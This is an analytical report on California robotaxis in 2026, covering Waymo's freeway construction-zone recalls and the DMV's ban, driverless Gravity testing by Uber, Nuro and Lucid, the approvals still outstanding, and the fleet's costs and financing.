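| June recall software and new procedures | 16 to 29 June | Better recognition, more weight on construction zones, lower speed inside them | Eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
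| Software update | 6 November | Less exposure to closed freeway lanes | Three cars on US 101 on 9 November |
| Freeway driving switched off | November | No freeway driving at all | None possible while it stays off |

Waymo has not explained publicly why the June software failed, but its description of the fix suggests a weakness. Several of the changes, including slowing down and responding better to emergency vehicles, took effect only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A single missed detection could therefore disable most of the new protection, whereas backup systems work best when they fail for different reasons.

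The measures for planned closures had a different limit, because they relied on accurate schedules. If Waymo knows that a crew will close a lane at ten o'clock, it can mark the lane as closed on its map and send cars another way, even if their sensors would have missed the cones. But crews start late, move to the next lane or respond to emergencies. The phrase "reduce exposure" suggests that the update of 6 November also worked by keeping cars away from closures, but it evidently did not stop cars from entering the lanes near Burlingame three days later.

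The sixth-generation cars may also be part of the explanation. The June recall did not cover them, and Wilkins reports that the autumn incidents involved both generations. The two systems have different numbers of cameras and lidars, so a fix tuned on one may perform differently on the other. Without a count of incidents by generation, nobody outside Waymo can tell how much this mattered.

The June fix may also have worked fairly well but still left too many failures. The recall filings list 13 events from April and May and 11 from October and November, but not the freeway miles driven or the number of closures the cars passed. If Waymo's cars passed five times as many closures in the autumn as in the spring, the fix would have cut the risk per closure by more than four-fifths. The DMV's decision would still be reasonable, because the danger to a crew depends on how many cars drive into its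 work zone.

### Waymo's defence

Waymo says that its cars enter closed freeway lanes only in unusual circumstances and that the closed-lane incidents led to no reported collisions or injuries. A spokesperson called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" in a statement that Wilkins reproduces.

The incidents are rare by mileage, but mileage is a poor measure because almost all of the miles driven contain no closed lane. State figures for remote assistance imply that Waymo's cars cover about 11 million miles a month in California alone, on all kinds of road, against 11 reported entries in less than six weeks. A more useful figure would be the share of closures that the cars handled correctly, which Waymo has not released.

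The absence of collisions in the 24 closure entries Waymo reported across the spring and autumn is good news but fairly weak evidence that such entries are safe. If each entry had carried a 10% chance of a collision, there would still have been about an 8% chance of no collisions in all 24. The true risk may well be lower. It may also vary a lot between an empty closed lane at noon and a crowded work site at midnight, so harmless entries in one setting prove little about the other.

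Waymo's assurance about collisions applies only to the closed lanes, since a collision prompted the hand-signal recall. Waymo also argues that its cars crash far less often than human drivers do, but its published comparison excludes freeways, so it does not show whether the claim holds on freeways.

### The school-bus fix under review

NHTSA was already examining whether an earlier Waymo recall had worked. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could drive on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dated 10 December, records that every affected car had already received the corrected software.

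On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", its procedure for checking whether a recall has fixed the defect. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when the fix was supposedly complete. The agency's earlier investigation documented Waymos passing stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, though Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

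This is strong evidence that the fix was incomplete, but much weaker evidence that it achieved nothing, because Waymo's fleet grew over the year and school districts that knew about the problem had reason to look for it. To tell whether the fix helped, NHTSA would need to compare the rate of incidents per stopped bus encountered before and after the update. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a Waymo that hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

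In both the school-bus and hand-signal faults, the car could respond correctly at first and then move off too soon. Waymo's December filing refers to features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, and such a rule might cause a car to move when it should wait. The closed-lane problem is somewhat different, because those cars often failed to recognise the closure at all. But all three situations involve a temporary instruction that overrides the permanent road layout.

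The DMV responded much faster than NHTSA, restricting Waymo's permits two days after the Burlingame incident. NHTSA opened its query almost a year after Waymo finished the school-bus update, and the cars kept driving past schools in the meantime. The difference partly reflects the agencies' powers. The DMV can remove one type of road from a company's operating domain while it waits for proof, whereas NHTSA usually relies on a recall, for which the manufacturer designs the remedy.

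### What changed for Bay Area riders

Waymo kept selling driverless rides in the Bay Area after the order. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the fleet is back to running mainly on local roads and minor state highways. A rider going from the Mission to North Beach in San Francisco would hardly notice the change, because few such trips need a freeway.

The order affected longer trips most because it barred Waymo's driverless cars from US 101 and Interstate 280, the two freeways that connect San Francisco with San José. The journey of almost 50 miles takes about 50 minutes at a steady 60 miles an hour, but about two hours on streets with traffic lights, at an average of 25 miles an hour. The cars also lost their most direct route to San Francisco's airport, along US 101.

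Riders had faced the same problem earlier in the year, during the pause that began in May. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* warned then that diversions could lengthen rides, and said people in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about slow trips before Waymo started using freeways. Slow trips also cost Waymo money, because a car that spends two hours taking one passenger down the Peninsula cannot carry anyone else during that time.

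The order also limits Waymo's use of the wider territory that California approved in August. The Bay Bridge between San Francisco and Oakland carries Interstate 80, so a driverless Waymo has no practical way to take a rider across. Waymo could still open a separate service on Oakland's streets, but could not connect it to the one in San Francisco.

Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane defect and that freeway driving remained off. By early December there was no sign that the DMV had lifted its order.

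## Driverless testing by Uber, Nuro and Lucid from 24 November 2026

On 24 November 2026, thirteen days after the DMV restricted Waymo's permits, Uber, Nuro and Lucid announced that their Gravity robotaxis had begun driving on public roads in the Bay Area with no safety operator. The first tests are in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, and the partners plan to add other Bay Area cities in 2027. Employees will become the first passengers "in the coming months", according to Maxwell, and the partners expect to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027. In January, Lucid (2026) had described a path to launch "later in 2026".

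All four cities are in Santa Clara County, more than 30 miles south of San Francisco, though some headlines, including that of Moon (2026), *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, put the tests in San Francisco. The mistake is easy to make because the region is officially called the San Francisco Bay Area, and Uber's employees had been riding Gravitys with safety operators around San Francisco since April. GeekRadar notes that the cars in Houston also still had operators in November.

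The four cities cover about 65 square miles of land, mostly suburban streets and office parks. Nuro has its headquarters in Mountain View, so its staff can reach a stranded car quickly. Waymo already sells driverless rides in the same part of the Bay Area.

### What the DMV permit allows

Nuro had permission for these tests more than six months before it announced them. It already held a driverless testing permit for its earlier vehicles, and the DMV amended that permit in the spring of 2026 to include the Gravity. InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For* dates the amendment to April, while most other reports date it to May. The amended permit covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties at speeds of up to 45 miles an hour, day or night, according to Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis*.

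In April 2024 the California DMV had listed Nuro for the same two counties, also at all hours, but at 25 to 35 miles an hour. The extra ten miles an hour matters because a car braking equally hard needs about 65% more road to stop from 45 miles an hour than from 35, so the software has to detect pedestrians from farther away.

Nuro would need another DMV permit amendment to test without an operator in San Francisco, which is a separate county. Coverage of the November announcement mentions no further amendment, and testing in the four announced cities does not require one. Nuro could extend the tests north through San Mateo County to San Francisco's city limits under its current permit.

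The speed limit effectively keeps the cars off freeways. Traffic on US 101 and Interstate 280, which both run through the test area, normally travels at 65 miles an hour or more, so a robotaxi limited to 45 would be a hazard to the cars behind it. The tests therefore won't show whether Nuro's software can handle closed freeway lanes, the problem that led the DMV to bar Waymo.

The limit would not matter much for a local service. A ten-mile trip from Palo Alto to Sunnyvale takes 24 minutes at an average of 25 miles an hour. But the 33-mile trip from Palo Alto to San Francisco would take about 80 minutes at that speed. Waymo's driverless cars have the same disadvantage while the DMV's order lasts.

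Weather may also restrict the tests. The 2024 version of the permit allowed wet roads, light rain, and light to moderate fog. If the DMV kept those conditions, the cars will have to stay parked during winter storms. Nuro has begun testing at the start of the Bay Area's rainy season. Waymo paused its own service in the area on 23 November, citing the weather, according to AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026).

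### How Nuro decided that the cars were ready

The DMV's permit allowed Nuro to remove the operators, but Nuro had to decide when. In a July 2025 announcement, which O'Melveny reproduces, the partners said Nuro would prepare a safety case covering "dozens of categories", using simulation, closed-course tests and road tests with an operator.

Suppose one claim in the safety case is that the car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. Engineers would divide this into smaller, testable claims. The sensors must detect the pedestrian soon enough, even at night. The software must predict that she will keep walking, and the brakes must slow the car as quickly as the software commands. The car must also stop if its main braking system fails at that moment.

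Engineers can also use one kind of testing to check another. On the track, they can run some of the simulated cases with a real car and a dummy to see whether the simulation predicted the result correctly. If an operator takes over on the road, engineers can replay the recording in simulation to estimate whether the car would have hit anyone.

Nuro describes its Las Vegas track as a stage between simulation and public roads. Its engineers verify new behaviours and changes to the driving model there before trying them in traffic, and rearrange the course to reproduce problems the fleet has encountered. They also test whether the car recovers properly when something fails. Nuro's driverless runs there before November are consistent with this use of the track.

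The process is sensible, but the partners do not appear to have published any results from it. Press accounts of the announcement do not include pass rates from the track, the number of simulated collisions, the Gravity's takeover rate or the standard Nuro set for removing the operators.

Nuro might well have useful numbers. If a system drives a given distance without a certain kind of failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about three per that distance. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its software was no worse, Nuro would need about 800,000 miles with an operator in which the software would have caused no injury crash even if the operator had never taken over. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover that distance in 80 days. The result would depend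 on how Nuro judged whether each takeover had prevented an injury crash, so outsiders would also need to see its method.

The DMV's next annual figures should include almost a full year of the Gravity's tests with operators but only about a week of driverless testing after the announcement, because the reporting year ended on 30 November.

### How many cars are driving without an operator

Kothari reports that the driverless tests include more than 100 Gravitys, all with better hardware and software than the cars in the previous phase, but AiSeek found no fleet size, trip count or distance for the new tests.

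The larger number probably covers the whole test programme. Nuro said in a release of 8 May that it operated nearly 100 Gravity engineering vehicles across several cities and states. Faisal (2026) reports in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver From Their Bay Area* that Lucid had delivered more than 100 cars for the programme by November. Kothari also gives "more than 100" as the number of cars that had been testing with operators in the Bay Area and Houston. The Houston cars still have operators, so the driverless fleet can hardly include every car in that count.

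The number of cars driving without an operator is not publicly known. Developers usually start with a few, because staff need to follow each car closely.

The staff watching the cars also matter more now. AiSeek reports that Nuro expects Uber to monitor the cars and provide remote assistance once the service is public, but it is unclear how many cars each assistant will look after. Uber has long supported riders and human drivers, but remote assistance is a different job, and Uber will need staff who meet California's new training rules before the launch.

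### The approvals still missing

Faisal calls the driverless tests the final step before a commercial launch. They may be the final engineering step, but Nuro and Uber still need permission to run the service.

| Approval | What it allows | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC drivered pilot | Free public rides with a safety operator | Nuro has held it since 7 May |
| DMV driverless testing | Tests with nobody at the wheel | Nuro holds it for two counties, up to 45 miles an hour |
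| CPUC driverless pilot | Free public rides with nobody at the wheel | No known application |
| DMV deployment | Running the Gravity for the public outside a test programme | Not filed as of May; no known application since |
| CPUC driverless deployment | Paid public rides with nobody at the wheel | Not filed as of May; no known application since |

Electrek reported in May that Nuro had filed for neither of the deployment approvals, and coverage of the November announcement mentions no later filing. CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* lists requests to charge for driverless rides, but a version last updated on 25 February 2026 is too old to show whether Nuro has filed since May. The April rules make it more doubtful that Nuro has applied to the DMV, because they allow a company to apply for deployment only after driverless testing, which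 the Gravity had only just begun. Nuro could have applied earlier only if the DMV accepted miles from its older vehicles.

Nuro already had a DMV permit for driverless deliveries with its R3 vehicle, according to Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads*. But a small delivery vehicle with no one inside is a poor precedent for an SUV carrying passengers, and the Gravity still needs a deployment permit, among other approvals, according to Electrek.

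Nuro's existing CPUC permit is narrow. According to the CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2026), the person at the wheel must hold the DMV's permit for test operators, so Uber's ordinary drivers could not do the job without one. The CPUC permit lets Nuro carry the public for free, but the partners appear to have limited rides to employees so far.

The Gravitys will also need commercial registration before Nuro or Uber can collect fares. In its request for an exemption, Nuro (2026) said its pilot fleet would include Toyota Priuses with commercial registrations and Gravitys with manufacturer registrations. On 7 May, the CPUC agreed to let Nuro use the Gravitys in the pilot for up to twelve months. In its September draft, the CPUC noted that manufacturer plates are meant for limited testing and demonstration, and that full deployment requires commercial registration.

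Ownership is another complication, because a carrier must normally own or lease the cars it lists with the CPUC. Nuro holds the pilot permit, but Uber or its fleet companies will own the production cars. The commission has granted exemptions for cars owned by a carrier's parent company, but Uber is an investor in Nuro, not its parent, so that exemption would not obviously apply. Nuro could lease the cars from Uber, or Uber could apply for its own authority. Neither should be difficult, but the companies have to resolve the question before they apply to charge fares.

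### Can the service open by the end of March?

31 March 2027 is 127 days after the announcement. Nuro must complete 50,000 miles of driverless testing before it can apply to the DMV for deployment. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would reach that total in 50 days, on 13 January. Fifty cars could do it in ten days at the same rate. The mileage requirement is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, unless the driverless fleet is very small or sits idle for much of the winter.

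The DMV must then review the safety case. The review is hard to predict because the current rules date only from April and Waymo's freeway failures have given the agency reason to ask more questions.

The last step is the CPUC's approval of paid driverless rides, and past decisions give a better idea of how long it might take. The table starts from the generous assumption that Nuro has its DMV deployment permit and files with the CPUC on 1 January 2027, then adds the time the commission took to decide each earlier request.

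| Earlier CPUC request | Days from filing to approval | Approval date for Nuro at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Nuro's drivered pilot, 2026 | 28 | 29 January |
| Waymo's expansion on the Peninsula and into Los Angeles, 2024 | 42 | 12 February |
| Waymo's expansion to San José, 2025 | 54 | 24 February |
| Waymo's expansion to 18 counties, 2026 | 198 | 18 July |
| Cruise's first paid driverless service, 2021–22 | 209 | 29 July |
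| Waymo's first paid driverless service, 2022–23 | 241 | 30 August |

Cruise filed its request on 5 November 2021, and the commissioners approved a night-time service in part of San Francisco on 2 June 2022. The two first-time requests are the closest precedents because the commissioners would also have to vote on Nuro's request. CPUC staff decided Waymo's expansions without a vote, and Waymo was already running a paid service when it asked for them.

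The CPUC approved Waymo's expansions 50 days after the DMV did in 2024, 63 days after in 2025 and 266 days after in 2026, according to the CPUC's dates. Even with a 50-day gap, the DMV would have to approve deployment of the Gravity by 9 February for CPUC approval to follow by 31 March.

The commission might move faster than it did for Cruise and Waymo, because those were its first decisions on paid driverless service. Its staff have since handled several requests and would be judging a fairly conventional car. But Waymo's latest expansion took much longer than the two before it, and CPUC staff will probably ask Uber and Nuro the same questions about large disruptions that they asked Waymo. Paid driverless rides look very unlikely to start by the end of March.

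A free service is more plausible. Nuro already has the DMV permit that the CPUC's driverless pilot requires, and would mainly need to add a passenger safety plan. The CPUC took four weeks to approve Nuro's drivered pilot and might take longer with the driverless one, but if Nuro applies in December or January, it could have approval before April.

The cars would also have to be ready for members of the public by then. Waymo's employees rode in its driverless cars for months in 2022 before the company entered the driverless pilot. Uber's employees had yet to take their first driverless ride when the partners announced the tests, so the new schedule allows at most four months of such rides. A shorter trial is not necessarily reckless, because Uber can learn from Waymo's experience and the Gravity had already carried employees with an operator for more than seven months.

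Whether the partners meet their launch date therefore depends on what they mean by a launch. Kothari describes paid rides, while GeekRadar and Maxwell refer only to a public launch. The partners could offer free driverless rides to selected Uber customers in March and reasonably say they had launched publicly on time. They could even say so if the rides had safety operators, which their current permit allows. Neither would be a paid driverless service like the one Waymo has sold since 2023.

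### Why the date moved

Press accounts of the November announcement give no reason for the delay. In the legal notice attached to *Uber, Nuro, and Lucid to Bring Robotaxi Service to Houston in 2027*, the partners had listed technology development, testing and validation, operations, and regulation among the things that could change their plans. Companies routinely include such warnings, so this one does little to explain the delay.

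The DMV had approved driverless testing of the Gravity by May, so Nuro was not waiting for that permit when it kept operators in the cars through the summer and autumn. Nuro's spokesperson, David Salguero, said in May that driverless tests would begin later in the year, without giving a date. Nuro probably needed the time to validate its software or prepare the cars. Factory production may also have contributed to the delay, since in late November Lucid was still some weeks from starting to build the commercial fleet.

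The original target was already doubtful by the spring if it meant paid driverless rides. When Nuro received its pilot permit on 7 May, it could not yet file with the CPUC because it did not have a DMV deployment permit for the Gravity. Even if it had filed the next day, approval at the pace of Cruise's first request would have come on 3 December, leaving four weeks to launch in 2026. According to Faisal, the partners were still planning in June to debut in 2026.

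## Plans for 2027 and after: how many vehicles, at what cost and by when

Uber has committed to buying at least 35,000 robotaxis from Lucid, nearly eight times the number of cars Waymo recalled in November 2026. At the end of that month, the partners had about 100 engineering cars, and Lucid was still weeks away from building the first car for the commercial fleet.

### What Uber has agreed to buy

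The July 2025 contract covered at least 20,000 Gravitys over six years, with first deliveries planned for 2026. In April 2026 Uber raised the figure by 15,000, according to WardsAuto. Some reports describe all 35,000 as Gravitys, but the announcement, as reproduced by O'Melveny, also includes Lucid's midsize vehicles, which are not yet in production. The announcement calls the larger figure a "purchase commitment".

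That commitment is firmer than a forecast but less firm than the headline number suggests. Under the 2025 contract, the obligation can lapse if Lucid stops making the Gravity. The contract's deadlines are redacted, so outsiders can't work out how many cars Uber must have bought by any given year. It is unclear whether the six-year period also applies to the larger order.

The plans for midsize cars are less certain. Lambert (2026) reports in *Lucid's $50,000 Cosmos spotted testing in California after 2027 delay* that Lucid has delayed its first midsize SUV, the under-$50,000 Cosmos, until 2027. Lucid now aims to start production in the second half of that year. According to Kothari, it has not said whether the midsize robotaxi will be a version of the Cosmos or a different vehicle. Either way, the robotaxi would still need its driving system fitted and tested, and probably could not carry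 the public before 2028.

Bolt, a European ride-hailing company, also plans to deploy at least 25,000 automated cars built on the same platform, according to Lambert (2026), *Lucid and Bolt to deploy 25,000 autonomous EVs across Europe*. If all 15,000 of Uber's extra cars were midsize, the two companies would together want at least 40,000 cars from a production line that does not yet exist.

### What the factory would have to build

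Lucid would have to build an average of 278 cars a month to reach 20,000 in six years. Part of that period has already passed, so the table also shows the rate if Lucid had only five years left. It compares each rate with Lucid's total output in the third quarter of 2026, which was 2,954 cars, or about 985 a month.

| Order | Delivery period assumed | Cars a month | Share of Lucid's recent output |
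|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Six years | 278 | 28% |
| 20,000 | Five years | 333 | 34% |
| 35,000 | Six years | 486 | 49% |
| 35,000 | Five years | 583 | 59% |

Lucid has spare capacity for this because it chose to cut output. The quarterly figures in Lambert (2026), *Lucid (LCID) Q3 deliveries drop 7% as it slashes production by 38%*, show that Lucid built 5,500 cars in the first quarter, or about 1,830 a month, but delivered only 3,093. It then cut production to sell off the surplus, and in the third quarter it built about 850 fewer cars a month than in the first. That spare capacity is more than even the fastest schedule in the table would need.

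Lucid would probably have to hire again to use that spare capacity and build several hundred robotaxis a month on top of its ordinary cars. In June it laid off 18% of its staff and stopped one of the two shifts at its Arizona factory, and the factory was still running only one shift in October, as Dnistran reported in *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory*. A shortage of parts could also slow robotaxi production. Earlier in the year, a supplier's problem with second-row seats delayed Gravity deliveries for 29 days, and the robotaxi needs lidar, computers and backup systems that the ordinary car does without.

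The test fleet is a poor guide to what the factory can do, because Lucid built those cars for engineers, in the number they needed. Lucid delivered the first car in September 2025, and the programme passed 100 vehicles on the road in August 2026, according to الاقتصادية's *لوسيد" تخفض استهلاكها النقدي 30 % وتزيد سيولتها 1.75 مليار دولار* (2026). That is about nine a month, so the slowest schedule in the table would mean a thirtyfold increase. Neither Lucid nor Nuro has yet shown that it can fit the driving system on the assembly line in volume.

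New factories and models rarely start at full speed. If robotaxi production began in January 2027 and rose steadily to 278 a month by December, Lucid would build about 1,800 cars that year.

Even that may be more than Uber can use. In September 2026 Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the Bay Area, where its service area was last reported at about 260 square miles. That is between four and five cars per square mile. The four cities where Nuro is testing cover about 65 square miles, so matching Waymo's density there would take about 300 cars, and probably fewer, since Waymo's figure includes the dense centre of San Francisco. The factory could supply that many in one or two months at the contract rate. In 2027, permits and territory therefore look more likely than production to limit the size of the fleet.

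### The price of the cars

Neither Uber nor Lucid has disclosed the robotaxi's price. The passenger version of the Gravity starts at $81,750 without automated driving equipment, according to Kothari. At that price, 10,000 cars would cost $817.5 million and 20,000 would cost $1.64 billion.

The *Financial Times*, cited by Capital Brief, estimated in 2025 that the original order was worth roughly $2 billion, including Nuro's sensor kit. That works out at $100,000 per car, about $18,000 more than the current list price. The estimate is rough, and Uber is unlikely to pay the full list price on an order this size, but $100,000 is a reasonable figure to use in calculations.

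A larger share of midsize cars would reduce the total cost. At list price, 35,000 Gravitys would cost $2.86 billion, while 10,000 Gravitys and 25,000 midsize cars at $50,000 each would cost $2.07 billion. This split is only an illustration, and both totals exclude the driving equipment.

Uber will also never have all these cars on the road at once if the first ones wear out before the last are delivered. If each car lasts five years and Lucid delivers 278 a month, the fleet would level off at about 16,700 cars after five years, because each month's new cars would only replace worn-out ones.

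### What the car adds to the cost of a ride

The cost of the car per ride is its price divided by the number of rides it gives over its working life. The calculation below assumes that the car works every day of the year and has no resale value. Waymo is the best available guide to the number of rides. In May 2026 it gave about 500,000 paid rides a week with just over 3,000 cars, according to Electrek, or about 24 per car per day. The $68,000 car represents a $50,000 midsize model with $18,000 of equipment, and the $150,000 car represents a Gravity whose equipment costs far more than the *Financial Times* assumed.

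| Price of car (assumed) | Service life (assumed) | Rides a day (assumed) | Car cost per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68,000 | 5 years | 24 | $1.55 |
| $100,000 | 5 years | 24 | $2.28 |
| $150,000 | 5 years | 24 | $3.42 |
| $100,000 | 3 years | 24 | $3.81 |
| $100,000 | 5 years | 12 | $4.57 |
| $100,000 | 3 years | 12 | $7.61 |

Halving the number of daily rides per car raises the cost of each ride more than adding $50,000 to the car's price does. A new service in a few suburbs may well start nearer to 12 rides a day than 24, so its early rides will be expensive to provide whatever Uber paid for the Gravity.

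The table understates the cost per ride of busy cars, because they wear out sooner. State figures for the third quarter of 2026 imply that Waymo's California cars drove about eight miles per ride, nearly half of them without a passenger. At 24 rides a day, a car would cover about 350,000 miles in five years. If it lasted only 300,000 miles, it would give 37,500 rides, and a $100,000 car would cost $2.67 per ride however quickly it reached that total. Driving fewer empty miles, so that each ride took six miles instead of eight, would lower the cost to $2.00.

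Borrowing adds to this cost. A company that repays a $100,000 car steadily over five years owes about half the price on average. At an assumed interest rate of 8%, it would pay about $4,000 a year in interest, or 46 cents a ride at 24 rides a day.

The Gravity's one advantage here is fast charging. Kothari reports that it can add 200 miles of range in as little as 11 minutes, so a quick charge could in principle restore the range used in a whole day's driving. That would leave more hours for passengers, provided the depot has powerful enough chargers and frequent fast charging does not wear the battery too quickly.

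All these figures exclude electricity, cleaning, insurance, repairs, remote assistance and whatever Nuro charges for its software. Uber drivers normally supply their own cars. With a robotaxi, Uber saves the driver's earnings, but it or a fleet company must pay for the car and everything else the driver used to provide, even when nobody wants a ride.

### Who pays for the fleet and looks after it

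Uber can own the cars itself or have fleet companies buy them. The second option would keep hundreds of millions of dollars of vehicles off Uber's books, but a lender would still have to finance them and would want to know what they would be worth if the service failed. Lucid designs the cars exclusively for Uber's service. Their steering wheels and pedals would make them easier to resell than a Cybercab, but a buyer probably wouldn't pay much for a high-mileage SUV with holes left by its removed sensors.

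The owner would also lose money if the DMV suspended Nuro's permits. During a three-month suspension, for example, the cars would earn nothing in California while the loan payments continued. A careful fleet company would therefore ask Uber to guarantee a minimum income per car. If Uber agreed, it would take back much of the risk, even though the fleet company owned the cars.

Uber and an unnamed third party are to maintain the cars, and Lucid is to provide warranty repairs. The robotaxi's undisclosed warranty terms could easily affect the cost of a ride as much as a change of a few thousand dollars in the purchase price.

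### Lucid's money

Lucid sells its cars for far less than it costs to make them. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $350 million and a gross loss of $258.3 million, according to Arab News' *Lucid secures access to additional $1.75bn in PIF financing* (2026). It delivered 3,806 cars, so its gross loss was nearly $68,000 per car. That figure includes the fixed costs of a half-used factory, so each additional car may lose less.

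The robotaxi order could help with this problem by adding 278 cars a month, which would raise Lucid's deliveries by more than a fifth and spread the factory's costs over more vehicles. But it would help only if Uber pays more for each car than the parts and labour cost, which can't be checked because the price is undisclosed.

Cash is the more immediate worry. Lucid (2026) reported using $1.04 billion of cash in the third quarter, including investment in plant and equipment, 30% less than in the second. At the end of September it had about $2 billion available, counting undrawn loans, down from the $4.2 billion that Lucid (2025) reported a year earlier. In November the Saudi Public Investment Fund increased its loan facility for Lucid by $1.75 billion, to $3.75 billion.

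Lucid expects this to last into the fourth quarter of 2027. At the third quarter's rate of spending, the money would run out around the end of August, so Lucid has to cut its average outflow to below about $940 million a quarter to reach October. That looks achievable, since the company has already made $800 million of the $1.4 billion in cash improvements it planned. But it also has to open a second factory, in Saudi Arabia, and launch the midsize car before the money runs out.

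Investors were not confident. Lucid's shares had traded close to $20 a year earlier, but fell to $3.02 on 30 October, well under half the price Uber had paid in April. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026) puts shareholders' equity at minus $2.1 billion, so the company's liabilities and preferred stock, which ranks ahead of ordinary shares, together exceeded its assets by that amount.

The Saudi fund raised its lending to Lucid twice in the year before November and has a factory in Saudi Arabia to protect, so the company's finances do not necessarily mean that it is about to fail. But Lucid's funding ends in 2027, while Uber's order runs into the early 2030s. Uber is relying on the fund to keep financing Lucid through several years when the robotaxi programme will bring in little.

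### How quickly the rivals are adding cars

Waymo's recalls give a rough idea of how fast its fleet is growing. It recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 and 4,488 in November, an increase of 617 in just over five months, or about 117 a month. But the June recall left out sixth-generation cars, so if Waymo already had all of its roughly 300 Ojais then, the fleet grew by only about 60 a month.

A recall count also doesn't show how many cars are carrying passengers, because some may be in a workshop, awaiting sensors or mapping a new city. Press reports put Waymo's fleet at about 3,000 cars in May, shortly before it recalled 3,871. Maxwell puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 in late November, when the recall that month covered nearly 500 more than that.

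Even so, the partners' original order requires 278 new cars a month for six years, more than twice Waymo's best estimated rate in the summer and autumn of 2026. Waymo already had a working service, permits in several states and paying customers waiting, while the partners would be starting from nothing.

Waymo could add vehicles faster. It fits its driving system to cars at a plant in Mesa, Arizona, with the contract manufacturer Magna, and said in 2025 that the plant could eventually produce tens of thousands of vehicles a year. Even 10,000 a year would be about 830 a month, far more than Waymo has added recently. It also plans to add the Toyota bZ4X, an electric SUV, in 2027. A model from a large carmaker would make Waymo less dependent on the Chinese-built Ojai, but Waymo would have to calibrate the sensors for a third vehicle and, under the CPUC's September draft, get another approval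 before adding it to its driverless service in California.

Tesla has by far the largest factories of the three, and Musk has spoken of building at least two million Cybercabs a year. Its output in late 2026 is harder to establish. Its mileage from July to September suggests that it ran an average of only 95 to 190 driverless cars, some of which were not Cybercabs.

If Tesla's software proves safe enough, the company could use its factory capacity to add cars far faster than Lucid, and Nevada has already cleared it for up to 5,000. But Tesla has no permit to run cars without a driver in California, so it cannot yet use that advantage in the Bay Area. For 2027, the partners are probably right to worry more about Waymo.

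### Uber's other suppliers

Uber has robotaxi partners besides Lucid and Nuro. In March 2026 it announced a deal with Rivian, another American electric carmaker, that could eventually put up to 50,000 robotaxis on its app. In November it began offering rides in Zoox's cars in Las Vegas. Maxwell describes Uber as increasingly competing with some of these partners. Zoox, for example, also offers rides through its own app.

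The Rivian figure is a maximum and the Lucid figure a minimum, so adding them to get 85,000 would be misleading. They do show that Uber wants several suppliers, which would let it favour the cheapest. If the Rivian turned out to cost less per ride, Uber would have little reason to buy more Lucids than its contract requires, so Lucid may sell it few cars beyond the minimum of 35,000.

Waymo supplies cars to Uber's app in Austin and Atlanta but competes with Uber for passengers in San Francisco. It plans to leave the app in January 2028 and will then compete with Uber in Austin and Atlanta too.

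That gives Uber about a year to find replacements. The Gravity is an obvious candidate, but the partners have announced only two markets, the Bay Area and Houston, and they may have few cars to spare by January 2028.

### Is a shared app an advantage?

Uber argues that a robotaxi earns more on an app that people already use and that also has human drivers. Riders do not need to download anything, and if a trip goes beyond the robotaxi's operating domain, or fog keeps the car in its depot, the app can send a human driver instead. When California barred Waymo from freeways, Waymo could offer its riders only the slow route down the Peninsula, while Uber could have offered them a human driver who could take the freeway.

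Human drivers can also take some of the rides at the busiest hours, so a company needs fewer robotaxis. Suppose robotaxis run 20 hours a day and charge overnight, and a district needs 50 rides an hour for 16 of those hours and 200 an hour for the other four. If each car can give two rides an hour, a company that uses only robotaxis needs 100 of them to serve everybody, and each averages 16 rides a day. On an app that also has human drivers, 50 robotaxis can give all the rides in the quiet hours and half of those at the peak, an average of 24 a day each, and human drivers give the remaining 400. If a car costs $100,000 and lasts five years, its purchase price works out to $2.28 a ride instead of $3.42.

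The weak point in this example is that drivers would get only the four busy hours and lose the other sixteen to robotaxis, and many would stop driving for Uber. Uber would then have to pay drivers more to work at the peak or buy more robotaxis, and either would reduce the saving. The advantage holds while robotaxis are a small part of the service, as they will be in 2027, but it is likely to shrink as the fleet grows.

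Waymo's history is another reason for doubt. It built a large business with its own app in San Francisco, where Uber was already established, so people evidently will download another app for a ride they like. Uber also has to share the fare with Nuro and a fleet owner, whereas Waymo keeps all of it when it sells the ride itself. Exclusivity also has a drawback, since an empty Gravity in Sunnyvale cannot pick up a passenger who books through Lyft, Uber's main American competitor.

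Waymo's high share of empty miles in California is weak evidence in Uber's favour, because Waymo's expansion may explain much of it and Uber has published no comparable figure for robotaxis on its own app. Austin and Atlanta will provide a better test. If Waymo's cars there give as many rides a day after January 2028 as they did through Uber, the shared app was never worth much to Waymo. A lasting drop would suggest that Uber brought in customers Waymo could not easily reach alone.

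### Houston in mid-2027

In June 2026 the partners announced Houston as their second city and planned to start there in mid-2027, about six months after opening in the Bay Area, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Uber, Nuro, Lucid plan Houston robo-taxi rollout by 2027*. The Bay Area date has since slipped, but Maxwell still lists Houston for 2027, so the partners may have only three or four months to learn from the Bay Area before they open in Houston.

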